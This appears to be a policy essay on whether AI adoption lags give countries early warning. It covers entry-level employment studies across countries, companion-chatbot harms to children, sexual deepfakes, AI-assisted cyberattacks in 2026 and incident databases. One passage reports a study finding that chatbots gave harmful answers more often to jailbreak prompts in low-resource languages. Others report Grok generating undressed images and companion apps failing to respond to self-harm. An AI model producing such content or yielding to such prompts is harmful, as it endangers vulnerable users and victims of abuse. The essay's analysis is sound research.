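Of the controls that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, education weakens their finding most. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the fall in the most exposed group from 18% to 9%. They argue that this may remove part of AI's own effect, since chatbots are best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the 9% figure is the better one. Education can't explain the whole fall, because the number of young workers also fell in exposed occupations that employ few graduates.

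The gap is also much smaller in data that represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP records but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller gap could be due to chance. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations.

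I think causes other than AI explain most of the gap that opened before 2024, and that the part since then is harder to explain without AI. But a cautious government abroad would want to know both the cause and the size. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, it still can't be sure of either, and four years is already longer than the usage lag of almost any rich country.

### The same test in four Nordic countries

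The Nordic countries are good places to repeat the American test because their tax and income registers cover nearly every employee, whereas the American data cover only people who work for one payroll company's clients.

Sweden's central bank raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses that gap and data on 4.6 million job adverts to separate the effects of the two events. After the rate rise, adverts in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to the others. After ChatGPT's release they fell by about another 6%, which could be chance.

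In Sweden, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers by the first half of 2025. It fell 4.9% among those aged 26 to 30 and rose 1.3% among those over 50. The fall for the youngest group was a little under half as large as an earlier American estimate of 13% in July 2025, which also compared jobs within the same employers. The 19% American gap isn't comparable because it doesn't hold the employer fixed. The Swedish groups were also diverging before ChatGPT, but in the opposite direction, so those earlier trends are unlikely to have caused the fall.

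Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the American analysis using Finnish income records for about 1.3 million private-sector workers a month, up to September 2025. Employment of young Finns fell slightly after 2022, but by about as much in jobs exposed to AI as in others. When the researchers compared workers within the same firm, exposed jobs had, if anything, gained young people. Finns were adopting generative AI, with 37% of those in work using it for their jobs in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier.

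In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, were able to identify who used chatbots, which the other studies could not do. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 the difference in earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

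Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, much as it had in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut their young staff no more than workplaces that didn't. This is the best evidence that something other than AI caused the pattern, though it has two weaknesses. About 40% of workers had used a chatbot even where employers did nothing to promote it, so the two groups of workplaces differed less in chatbot use than they might appear to. The records also end in late 2024, when the American fall was only starting to show up within firms.

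*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) found no effect on the employment of people aged 21 to 30 in Norway. Norway should have been the clearest case, since Norwegians use generative AI more than Americans do. The paper followed all private-sector employees until February 2026. Among those aged 21 to 30, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI grew about 2% more than in the least exposed, with a range from 2% less to 7% more.

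Hernæs and Kostøl got a very different result when they copied the American design, which follows full-time workers aged 22 to 25 at a fixed set of firms. Employment in the most and least exposed groups moved together until spring 2025. The most exposed group then fell behind, and by February 2026 the gap was about 30%, larger than the American one. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the gap is only about 3% because it opened late. Hernæs and Kostøl give this result little weight because the two groups had also moved apart before ChatGPT. Young Norwegians may also have moved to newer firms, which the fixed set leaves out.

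| Country | Ages | Data end | Most exposed jobs compared with less exposed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22–25 | June 2026 | 19% lower |
| Sweden | 22–25 | First half of 2025 | 5.5% lower within the same employers |
| Finland | 22–25 | September 2025 | No lasting gap |
| Denmark | Early career | December 2024 | Lower, but not because of firms that adopted chatbots |
| Norway | 21–30 | February 2026 | No significant gap |
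| Norway | 22–25 | February 2026 | No gap until spring 2025, then about 30% lower |

The fall is most consistent across countries among software developers. Hernæs and Kostøl put the fall in employment of young developers at about 18% in Norway, 20% in the United States and 44% in Sweden, though the methods behind the three figures differ. The American record might therefore have been a fair guide for developers, but it was a poor one for exposed jobs as a whole. Technology firms everywhere also hired too many people during the pandemic, which, along with AI, may have contributed to the fall in all three countries.

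The American evidence first appeared in August 2025, too late to serve as an early warning for any of these countries. By then, the decline in Sweden had been growing for more than a year, and the gap in Norway, if it is real, had already opened.

### Job adverts and hiring in other countries

There is less evidence from outside the Nordic countries, and much of it comes from job adverts. Hernæs and Kostøl cite a study by Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, which found that British employment was 0.3% lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure to AI, with most of the difference in junior and well-paid posts. This is far smaller than the American gap.

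*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tracks British job adverts since 2017. After 2022, adverts for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to others, but the relationship between exposure and adverts had been shifting before ChatGPT. The more exposed occupations also tend to be ones people can do from home (the correlation is 0.82), so the adverts can't show whether AI exposure or remote work mattered.

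*Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, by the think tank British Progress, used official survey data up to March 2026 and found that employment in Britain had grown in occupations exposed to AI. An earlier British Progress report put the gain at between 5% and 10%, while the least exposed occupations, such as bricklaying and street cleaning, lost between 2% and 4% of their jobs. But these figures cover workers of all ages, so they don't show whether young people in Britain are finding it harder to start work. American totals also look healthy, despite the fall in entry-level jobs.

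Hiring records suggest that entry-level hiring has also fallen in Britain, Canada and Australia. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that juniors' share of new hires in these countries and the United States has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Entry-level hires are down 14% to 29%, while senior hires are up. Similar falls in four economies suggest a common cause, which may be AI or the spread of remote work, because beginners are harder to train remotely.

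Ireland's finance ministry reported a similar pattern. Its paper, described in Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early-Career Jobs*, found weaker job growth over two years in the industries most exposed to AI, particularly for young workers. But American companies run much of Ireland's technology industry, so head offices in California may have caused some of the slowdown by freezing hiring.

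In the widest study, Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries. Adverts for occupations with many tasks exposed to AI fell by 6.1% on average after ChatGPT's release, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). AI may not explain the whole fall, because most central banks were raising interest rates at the same time. In Sweden, where researchers could separate the two events, most of the fall in adverts followed the rate rise.

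One result is that AI's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. If it does a personnel officer's paperwork, the judgement calls remain, fewer people can do the job, and pay rises. If it does the hard part, as with junior software engineers, the job needs less expertise and pay falls. Wages could therefore move in opposite directions in two countries with equal exposure to AI, if it takes over mostly routine tasks in one and mostly hard tasks in the other.

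### Why the results differ

American firms can dismiss people unusually easily, and Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that this may explain why Finland has not had the same fall. I don't find this convincing, because American firms reduced their young staff by hiring fewer of them, and employment protection doesn't stop a firm from leaving a post empty. Kauhanen and Rouvinen themselves point out that Denmark also protects jobs weakly, yet Danish firms that adopted chatbots did not cut staff. King's College London reports that job adverts fell by more in countries with stricter protection, probably because firms hesitate to hire people they may not be able to dismiss later. If so, strong protection makes the fall in entry-level jobs worse for young people.

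Wage bargaining doesn't explain the differences either. Norwegian unions and employers negotiate minimum rates for whole industries, so a firm that needs fewer beginners can't easily cut their pay and must hire fewer instead. Employment should then fall further in Norway than in the United States, where pay is more flexible. But American pay hardly moved, and the broader Norwegian estimate shows no fall in jobs. Hernæs and Kostøl also note that the four Nordic countries have similar institutions but different results, so institutions can't be the only reason.

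Interest rates explain the fall in job adverts better than the fall in young people's jobs. Norway's policy rate had reached its peak of 4.5% by January 2024, more than a year before the gap among its youngest workers opened. Sweden's gap also grew fastest well after the first rate rise.

Young people may also be avoiding exposed jobs. Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe a Swiss study by Daniel Goller and his co-authors, who found that after ChatGPT's release teenagers searched less for apprenticeships in occupations that need strong language and reasoning skills. The number of contracts they signed didn't fall immediately, but firms had weaker applicants to choose from. If enough young people avoid exposed jobs, their employment in those jobs falls even if no firm replaces anyone with AI.

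Some of the disagreement probably comes from how economists measure exposure to AI. They have mostly rated American tasks and matched American job titles to foreign ones, and more than half the Norwegian occupations with a score have at least one imperfect match. The Swedish team used a different index, built from AI's scores on benchmarks. When they switched to the index used in the American study, more of the fall in job adverts was associated with ChatGPT and less with interest rates. In Norway, ranking jobs by how often people delegate the work to Claude gave a slightly clearer fall for young workers than ranking them by how much of it a chatbot could do in theory. The Finnish team tried both kinds of measure and found nothing with either.

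Comparisons between countries also depend on the age bands used. In the American data, the fall in the most exposed group is 18% for people aged 22 to 25 and about 5% for those aged 26 to 30. A Norwegian estimate for everyone aged 21 to 30 covers both groups, so it would show a fall smaller than 18% even if Norway were exactly like the United States. Finnish graduates start work later than American ones, so a 23-year-old may not be at the same career stage in both countries.

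Studies with too little statistical power may also miss small effects. Hernæs and Kostøl tested how far their Norwegian result depends on the assumption that exposed and unexposed jobs would have moved together without AI. If they allow the two groups to diverge by as much as the groups did before ChatGPT, the possible effects range from a fall of 38% to a rise of 74%, which is compatible with both the American result and its opposite.

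Hernæs and Kostøl also publish a monthly dashboard, kiindeksen.no, modelled on the American *Canaries dashboard*. Its data are about three months old. The headline number compares employment growth since October 2022 in the most and least exposed jobs, across all ages. It moved from +1.7 to −0.2 percentage points during the year to February 2026, but its standard error is about 2, so a real change would have to reach about 4 points to be distinguishable from noise. The most exposed American jobs have grown only about 2 points less than the average, so a similar gap in Norway could be too small to detect in the headline number. The dashboard's separate figures for young workers are more likely to give an early sign.

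To decide how much weight to give the American evidence, a government could first check how similar its software, customer service and clerical jobs are to American ones, then look at the hiring of people under 26 in those jobs.

### How much work is exposed in poorer countries

All the countries in the table are rich. In poorer ones, far fewer people do the kind of work that chatbots can do. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated the AI exposure of 141 countries by weighting each occupation's exposure by the number of people who do it:

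n = [sum over occupations of (c × e)] / [sum over occupations of c]

Here c is the number of workers in an occupation, e is the occupation's exposure score, and n is the country's exposure. The employment figures come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. To produce the exposure scores, ILO researchers asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far AI could automate a sample of their tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers trained a model to score the remaining tasks.

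The share of workers in office-type jobs (managers, professionals, technicians and clerks) accounts for 91% of the variation in AI exposure between countries. These jobs make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. To illustrate with invented scores, if each of these jobs had an exposure of 0.45 and every other job 0.15, the United States would score 0.33, India 0.19 and Mozambique 0.17. In the real figures, Luxembourg has the highest exposure at 0.37, because of its banks, and Burundi has the lowest at 0.14.

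The index makes poor countries look more exposed than they are. In the invented example, the United States has 12 times Mozambique's share of office jobs but only twice its exposure, because farm work scores above zero. In Burundi, people who farm, fish or hunt to feed themselves account for 69% of the country's exposure, though few of them will use a chatbot for that work.

Jobs with the same title may also involve different tasks in different countries. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, in a working paper for the ILO, used skills surveys to show that workers in developing countries do much less analytical work than people in the same occupation in rich countries. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) scores tasks separately for 124 countries because some work that is worth automating in Chicago is not worth automating where wages are low and equipment is scarce. Its local scores improved predictions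 of firms' AI use in 19 of the 23 European countries tested. Countries with more informal work were less exposed overall, but AI would replace the worker instead of helping in a larger share of their exposed tasks.

If employment among young office workers fell by the same percentage in India as in the United States, India's loss would be roughly a quarter as large relative to its workforce. The loss would matter more than its size suggests, because office-type jobs make up 14% of India's employment but 30% of its wages. They are also the jobs that graduates and their families paid for an education to get.

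A country's overall lag in AI use may be a misleading guide to when its entry-level jobs would fall. The Global South trails the Global North by about two years in using generative AI, but that average includes farmers and people who are not online. An Indian software developer may use the same tools in the same week as an American one, so the lag may be close to zero for the workers most at risk.

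Programmes copied from rich countries could also miss the people affected. Women are more exposed to AI than men in 91% of the countries that Murugan and colleagues compared, mainly because more of them do clerical and sales work. In India and Pakistan, men are more exposed because women there more often work on farms or in household businesses.

### Jobs and income that depend on other countries

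Outsourced work can disappear because of AI use abroad, as some Mexican factory jobs did because of American robots. By their industry association's count, IT and outsourcing firms employed between five and six million Indians in 2025, about 1% of the country's workers. Murugan and colleagues therefore overstate India's dependence when they describe India and the Philippines as countries where a large share of the labour force depends on call centres. The Philippine industry employed nearly two million people, or about 4% of workers. The work is geographically concentrated, so a decline would hit a few cities hard.

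The size and direction of the effect are uncertain. In one large call centre that Murugan and colleagues cite, staff with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. If the number of calls stays the same, the centre needs about 13% fewer hours of work (1 − 1/1.15). But the least experienced staff gained most, and if AI narrows the gap between new and veteran agents, companies may find it easier to move work to countries with lower wages. A chatbot that handles the whole call would remove the work.

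The same doubt applies to software. If American firms stopped hiring junior programmers because they could buy the work more cheaply from India, Indian programmers would have gained work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people also lost ground in jobs exposed to AI that are hard to do from home, let alone from abroad, such as bank teller and receptionist. Offshoring is therefore unlikely to explain the whole American fall, but it may explain some of the fall among programmers. An Indian official who saw only the American employment figures couldn't tell whether to expect more work or less. Orders from foreign clients and the number of graduates that the large Indian IT firms recruit would be better signals, and they would be available sooner than economists' estimates.

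Remittances, the money that migrants send home, are another link between countries. Tajikistan's own jobs are less exposed to AI than the average country's, but money from Tajiks working in Russia equals 37% of Tajikistan's GDP. Murugan and colleagues therefore count Russia's exposure as partly Tajikistan's, which moves Tajikistan above the average. They make the same adjustment for Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, where remittances equal about 25% of GDP and more than 80% come from the United States.

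This adjustment probably exaggerates the danger because it assumes that migrants do the same mix of jobs as other workers in their host country. Many Tajiks in Russia work on building sites, and construction is the least exposed of the 22 broad occupational groups that Frank and colleagues scored, at 0.07 compared with 0.74 for computing. AI could still reduce those workers' earnings indirectly, for example if Russian office workers lost their jobs and then bought fewer new flats or competed for manual work. To anticipate this, Tajikistan's government would need to track building work and migrants' wages in Russia, because it would learn very little from the number of Russians who use chatbots.

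## AI safety harms that arrive late and those that arrive everywhere at once

An Indian programmer can lose work because a firm in California has started using AI, and India's low use of AI does not delay that. Safety harms also differ in how much they depend on local use. A companion chatbot can make a lonely teenager dependent on it only if the teenager uses it, so a country with few users will have few cases. Sexual deepfakes need much less local use, since one pupil with a phone can make fake nude pictures of a whole class. Hackers using AI can attack a country where nobody uses it. A lag in adoption can therefore give a country useful warning about companion apps, very little about deepfakes and none about cyberattacks.

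### Companion apps and children

Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. The best known, Character.AI, had about 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2025. Nearly 160,000 of them were in Australia that June, according to a statement from the online safety regulator, eSafety (Medianet, 2025).

Small countries may see the harm late simply because serious cases are rare. Suppose that one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm each year (an invented rate). There would be about 200 cases a year worldwide but only one or two in Australia, which would have a 20% chance of seeing none in a given year. Small countries therefore have good reason to watch larger ones.

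Most of the evidence has come from American lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months. She filed the case in October 2024 (OpenClassActions, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*), and families in other states sued too. A year later the company announced that it would start checking users' ages and, from 25 November 2025, bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters (Fortune, 2025). By then the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, was investigating how chatbots affect children (Fortune, 2026).

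In January 2026 Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google, and families in New York, Colorado and Texas settled four other cases. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not available. The cases ended before any court decided whether the chatbots caused the harm, so a foreign health ministry waiting for that answer would have waited more than 14 months without getting it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review by more than 100 experts. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but they may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data.

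Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to license the company's intellectual property for $20 million. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. The company says the service will keep running, so other countries can't count on lawsuits to remove it.

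Other countries also had warnings before the United States did. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children. The next month a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot on the app Chai. Even so, in the third quarter of 2025 Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

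According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* (2025), Australia registered industry codes covering companion chatbots in September 2025, only eleven months after Garcia sued, and the codes took effect on 9 March 2026. Companion services must now either stop their chatbots producing sexually explicit material or check users' ages, and they must offer crisis information. Companies that disobey an order to comply face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

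On 16 October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered four AI companion companies to explain how they protected children. None had robust age checks. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety and Chai had 6.5, while Nomi and Chub AI had nobody dedicated to it. Chub AI had blocked some content in Australia but showed users there a message suggesting they use a VPN.

The companies changed some of their practices, though not always because of the notices. Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October, two weeks before eSafety sent the notices. Chai ended free access for Australians. Character.AI removed chat for Australian under-18s in early 2026, later than it had announced.

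Other governments followed at different speeds. China published draft rules in December 2025 and adopted them in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CGTN (2026) reported that the rules bar companies from offering minors virtual companions or partners. The rules took effect on 15 July, 21 months after Garcia's lawsuit.

The American states were no faster than the countries watching them. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with such laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine start in 2027. The laws also differ in which products they cover and what they require, so a foreign government looking to the United States for a model law would have to choose among them.

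The European Commission proposed its KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) explains that the Act would make companies avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, chatbots could not reuse what a child had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Roeingh's main objection is that nobody has defined where attachment ends and dependency begins. Before launch, a company would have to predict a harm that may take weeks or months of ordinary conversations to appear.

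The proposal covers general chatbots as well as companion apps, and eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 suggests why that matters. Only 8% had ever used a companion app, but 79% had used either a companion or an assistant such as ChatGPT. Of those, 54% had used it for purposes such as talking about their feelings or getting advice on what to do, which is 43% of all the children surveyed (0.79 × 0.54). Counting only companion apps could therefore make widespread use in Australia look years away when it has already arrived. The lower house has since passed an amendment on chatbots that encourage children to depend on them, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

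### Sexual deepfakes in schools

A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, learned that boys they knew had made and shared fake nude pictures of them. Girls at a high school in New Jersey reported the same thing the next month.

South Korea had its crisis in August 2024, when journalists and students exposed Telegram channels where users shared fake sexual images of women and girls, many of them sorted by school or university. Police recorded 156 deepfake sex crimes in 2021, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. Some of the increase must come from victims who went to the police because of the publicity. Police caught 682 suspects in 2024, 548 of them aged 10 to 19.

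Those 548 offenders were about one in every 8,500 South Koreans of that age. If so few offenders can cause a national crisis, a country where only 5% of people use AI already has enough users for one.

In most countries the law came after the first school cases, or covered only part of the problem.

| Country | What the law covered | In force |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Making sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them | June 2020 |
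| United Kingdom | Sharing them | January 2024 |
| Australia | Sharing them, under federal law | September 2024 |
| South Korea | Possessing or viewing them, and making them without intent to distribute | October 2024 |
| United States | Publishing them, under federal law | May 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Making them | February 2026 |
| United States | Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2026 |

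South Korea had a law against sexual deepfakes four years before its crisis, because celebrities and other women there were already frequent targets. The law did not cover people who only watched them, or who said they had made the images for themselves. Parliament closed those gaps on 26 September 2024, about a month after the scandal broke. Police continued to record more than a thousand cases a year afterwards.

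Confirming the harm took almost no time because the victims could describe it and the police could trace the images. But the lag was also close to zero, with one month between the Spanish and American cases, so subtracting the time a government needed to act left a negative usable warning time. South Korea, however, had 11 months after the Spanish case, which was more than enough time to act, given how quickly it later changed the law.

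Sometimes an AI harm appears in many countries at once. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and it produced many such images, including some of children. People in every country with access to X could do this on the same day. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later, before any richer country had done so. When one company's product causes the harm everywhere, the company can also reduce it everywhere by changing the product, but this remedy does not exist for image software that people download and run themselves.

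Bengio and colleagues say the existence of these abuses is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. Police counts like South Korea's are an exception, but they depend on victims coming forward.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both cyberattacks and cyber defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, as quoted in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The warning was right, and the rise in cyberattacks began about three months later.

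Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Even a specialist agency took about two months to recognise the change. Three weeks before the report, officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them.

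Japan has the clearest numbers. Businesses there must report leaks of personal data, and the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the monthly number of reports involving unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
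| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October (first 16 days) | 830 | 51.9 |

From April to September, reports grew by about 13% a month. That trend would have led to about 340 reports in October, but at the pace of the first 16 days, the month would have brought about 1,600. Japan had 1,256 in the entire previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The commission estimated that leaks since April had affected about 260 million people. That total is twice Japan's population because the commission counted people again each time their data leaked.

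The number of attacks probably rose by less than the number of reports, because if hackers break into a contractor, the contractor and its clients may each report the same breach. On the other hand, the total leaves out banks and telephone companies. The commission does not record whether attackers used AI, but *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of the website Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. The timing is consistent with this, since the increase came just after the one in Britain.

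The FBI warned on 5 December that criminals and other attackers had been using AI against organisations worldwide since at least October, in several critical sectors including government and law enforcement. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026), follows a White House order to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the American agency responsible for cybersecurity said earlier that week it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. Hackers had also broken into the European Commission's systems in October.

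Japan trails the United States by about 16 months in its use of generative AI, but its breach reports jumped in the same month that the worldwide campaigns began, according to the FBI. If Japan's government had planned around its usage lag, it would have expected the attacks in early 2028.

In this case, a general warning about what AI could do, rather than another country's experience, gave countries time. The British agency says that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. A government or company could therefore have prepared without knowing when the attacks would start, and better security would have been worth having even if the June warning had been a false alarm.

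### Why a later country may be hit harder

An hour of AI use is probably riskier in some countries than in others, although the comparison so far has assumed equal risk. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) found that two versions of ChatGPT were about three times as likely to give harmful answers to prompts in languages with little text online as to prompts in widely written languages. Developers do much of their safety training and testing in English, and the training carries over only partly to other languages.

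A much smaller difference would cancel the benefit of low use. The Global North's rate of generative AI use is about 1.8 times the South's, so if each user in the South faced 1.8 times the risk, harm per head would be equal in the two regions. At three times the risk, harm per head would be about 70% higher in the South. This is only an illustration, because the threefold figure comes from 2023 models, and many people in the South use English, Spanish or other widely written languages.

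The gap in safeguards may also be closing. Chatbots have improved quickly in languages such as Korean, and understanding a language better should help them recognise dangerous requests in it. But companies have less reason to test for safety in a language that brings them little money, even if their models work well in it.

Companies also employ few people who could notice a problem in a small market. Nomi had only seven employees, too few to review conversations in dozens of languages. Facebook had far more money but only a handful of Burmese speakers in the years before the violence in Myanmar.

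Weak institutions add to the risk because companies often improve their products only where a regulator makes them. Chai ended free access in Australia, but children in countries whose governments had never written to the company got no such protection. Australia could demand answers because it had a specialised regulator, a law that required replies and a market that companies wanted to keep. Chub AI's withdrawal shows that a country can also drive a company out, which may be good for that country's children.

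Countries that adopt AI later may at least start with safer products. A teenager who first opened Character.AI in 2026 faced restrictions that did not exist when Garcia's son used it. This advantage is smaller for cheap apps built on models that anyone can modify. Volunteers had altered all of the models behind Chub AI, and the company did not check the inputs and outputs of every model. As better-known companies tighten their rules, children in countries with weak enforcement may end up using apps like these.

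### Incident databases as warnings

If a government can't rely on its adoption lag for early warning, it could still watch for new kinds of harm as they appear anywhere. For this purpose, several organisations collect reports of harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database, open to the public since 2020, relies on people to submit news reports, which its editors check and group into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. Its software scans large numbers of news articles each day and picks out those describing harm, or a risk of harm, from AI.

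These databases are useful for learning that a harm can happen. The Belgian death in 2023 is in the AI Incident Database, so an official who read the entry would have known about the danger of companion chatbots 19 months before Garcia sued. But the official would have had to pick it out from hundreds of other entries, most of which did not lead to anything larger.

They are much worse at showing how common a harm is, or where. The number of entries for a country depends on three things:

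entries = incidents × share that the press reports × share of those reports that the database finds

Suppose two countries each have 100 incidents a year, and local newspapers in each report 20 of them. The database finds all 20 in the English-speaking country. In the other, it finds only 2, because English-language newspapers cover one in ten of the local stories. The second country therefore looks ten times safer. If English-language newspapers then take more interest and cover half the stories, the second country's count rises from 2 to 10, and an analyst would see a fivefold increase in harm even though the number of incidents had not changed.

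The OECD's monitor began with articles in English, so it was biased from the start toward harms reported in that language. For example, South Korean police were recording more than 150 deepfake cases a year by 2021, but the foreign press paid little attention until August 2024. A government that followed the story in English would have dated the problem about three years too late and might have thought it had appeared suddenly. The bias is worst for the countries that most need to learn from one another, since a case in Indonesia may be more relevant to a government in West Africa than one in Florida.

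Reading news in more languages would help. So would counting only the first appearance of each type of harm in each country, which takes one report, instead of counting every entry. In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for incident reports so that governments could compare cases across languages, but it is useful only if someone is required to fill it in.

Because reporting is compulsory in Japan, its breach figures don't depend on which stories interest newspapers, and the jump was visible within two weeks of the last report counted. A foreign official could have seen it on 31 October, more than three weeks before the British agency announced its own rise. But the figures don't record what caused the breaches, and the incident databases that do record AI's role don't provide a reliable count. Adding a question about AI to Japan's form would only partly fix this, because a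 company whose customer data has just been stolen often can't tell what tools the thieves used.

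## Whether governments can act in the time a lag gives them

Japanese companies must report data breaches, so officials there saw the jump in attacks within weeks. American firms don't have to report hiring fewer graduates, and the first payroll study of the fall in entry-level jobs came out in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Most rich countries trail the leaders in generative AI by about a year, so the study came too late to warn them. Poorer countries may still have a year or two. That is long enough to pay people through an existing system, but far too short to write and enforce a law at the European Union's pace.

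### The sum for entry-level jobs

Usable warning time is the usage lag minus the time researchers take to confirm the effect and the time the follower country takes to act. For generative AI, the Global South lags the Global North by 12 to 42 months.

Detection took at most 33 months, and probably less, because that count starts on the day ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone used it at work. The count also includes the delay between adoption and effect, which follower countries will probably have too. Within American firms, the fall among young workers became statistically significant only in 2024. If AI began to reduce hiring in the middle of that year, economists took about 12 months to detect the effect.

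If a country is 12 months behind and detection takes 33 months, it is 21 months late before it starts to act. If it is 24 months behind and detection takes 12 months, it has 12 months to act. The most favourable figures, a 42-month lag and 12 months for detection, leave 30 months.

Detecting the fall is easier than confirming its cause. The best estimate of the South's lag is two years, and if the effect began in mid-2024, its cause has already been uncertain for longer than that.

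Some poor countries may have more time than this, because an effect that appears only at the North's present level of use would not reach the South until 2029 or 2030. Outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines have less, because their clients abroad decide when to stop sending them work.

### How long laws and programmes take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT was released 19 months later, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the rest. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to fine the makers of general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the EU agreed in June 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into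 products.

South Korea was not much faster. Members of its parliament introduced a first AI bill in 2020, and parliament passed a law in December 2024. The law took effect in January 2026, but the government would not impose fines for at least another year.

Vietnam's AI law went from consultation to force in five months. Digital Policy Alert records that the science ministry opened the consultation on 29 September 2025, the National Assembly adopted the law on 10 December, and it came into force on 1 March 2026. Companies whose systems were already running have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance. The speed made the law less clear. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, found many vague points that the government still had to clarify. Le and Do point out in *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* that the law also replaced a framework Vietnam had passed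 only in mid-2025.

These laws show how fast legislatures can move, but they mostly regulate how companies build and use AI systems, so they would do little for a graduate who can't find a first job. A government worried about entry-level jobs would be more likely to change what schools teach, pay for training or support people's incomes.

Curriculum changes take years to reach the job market. In January 2012 England's education secretary announced that schools would drop their computer lessons, which concentrated on office software, and pupils started a new computing curriculum in September 2014. The 11-year-olds who began it then turned 21 in 2024. The new lessons included programming, and young software developers are now the group whose employment has fallen most consistently across countries. Programming may still have been worth teaching, but a reform that takes 12 years to produce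 a graduate depends on a forecast of the job market 12 years ahead.

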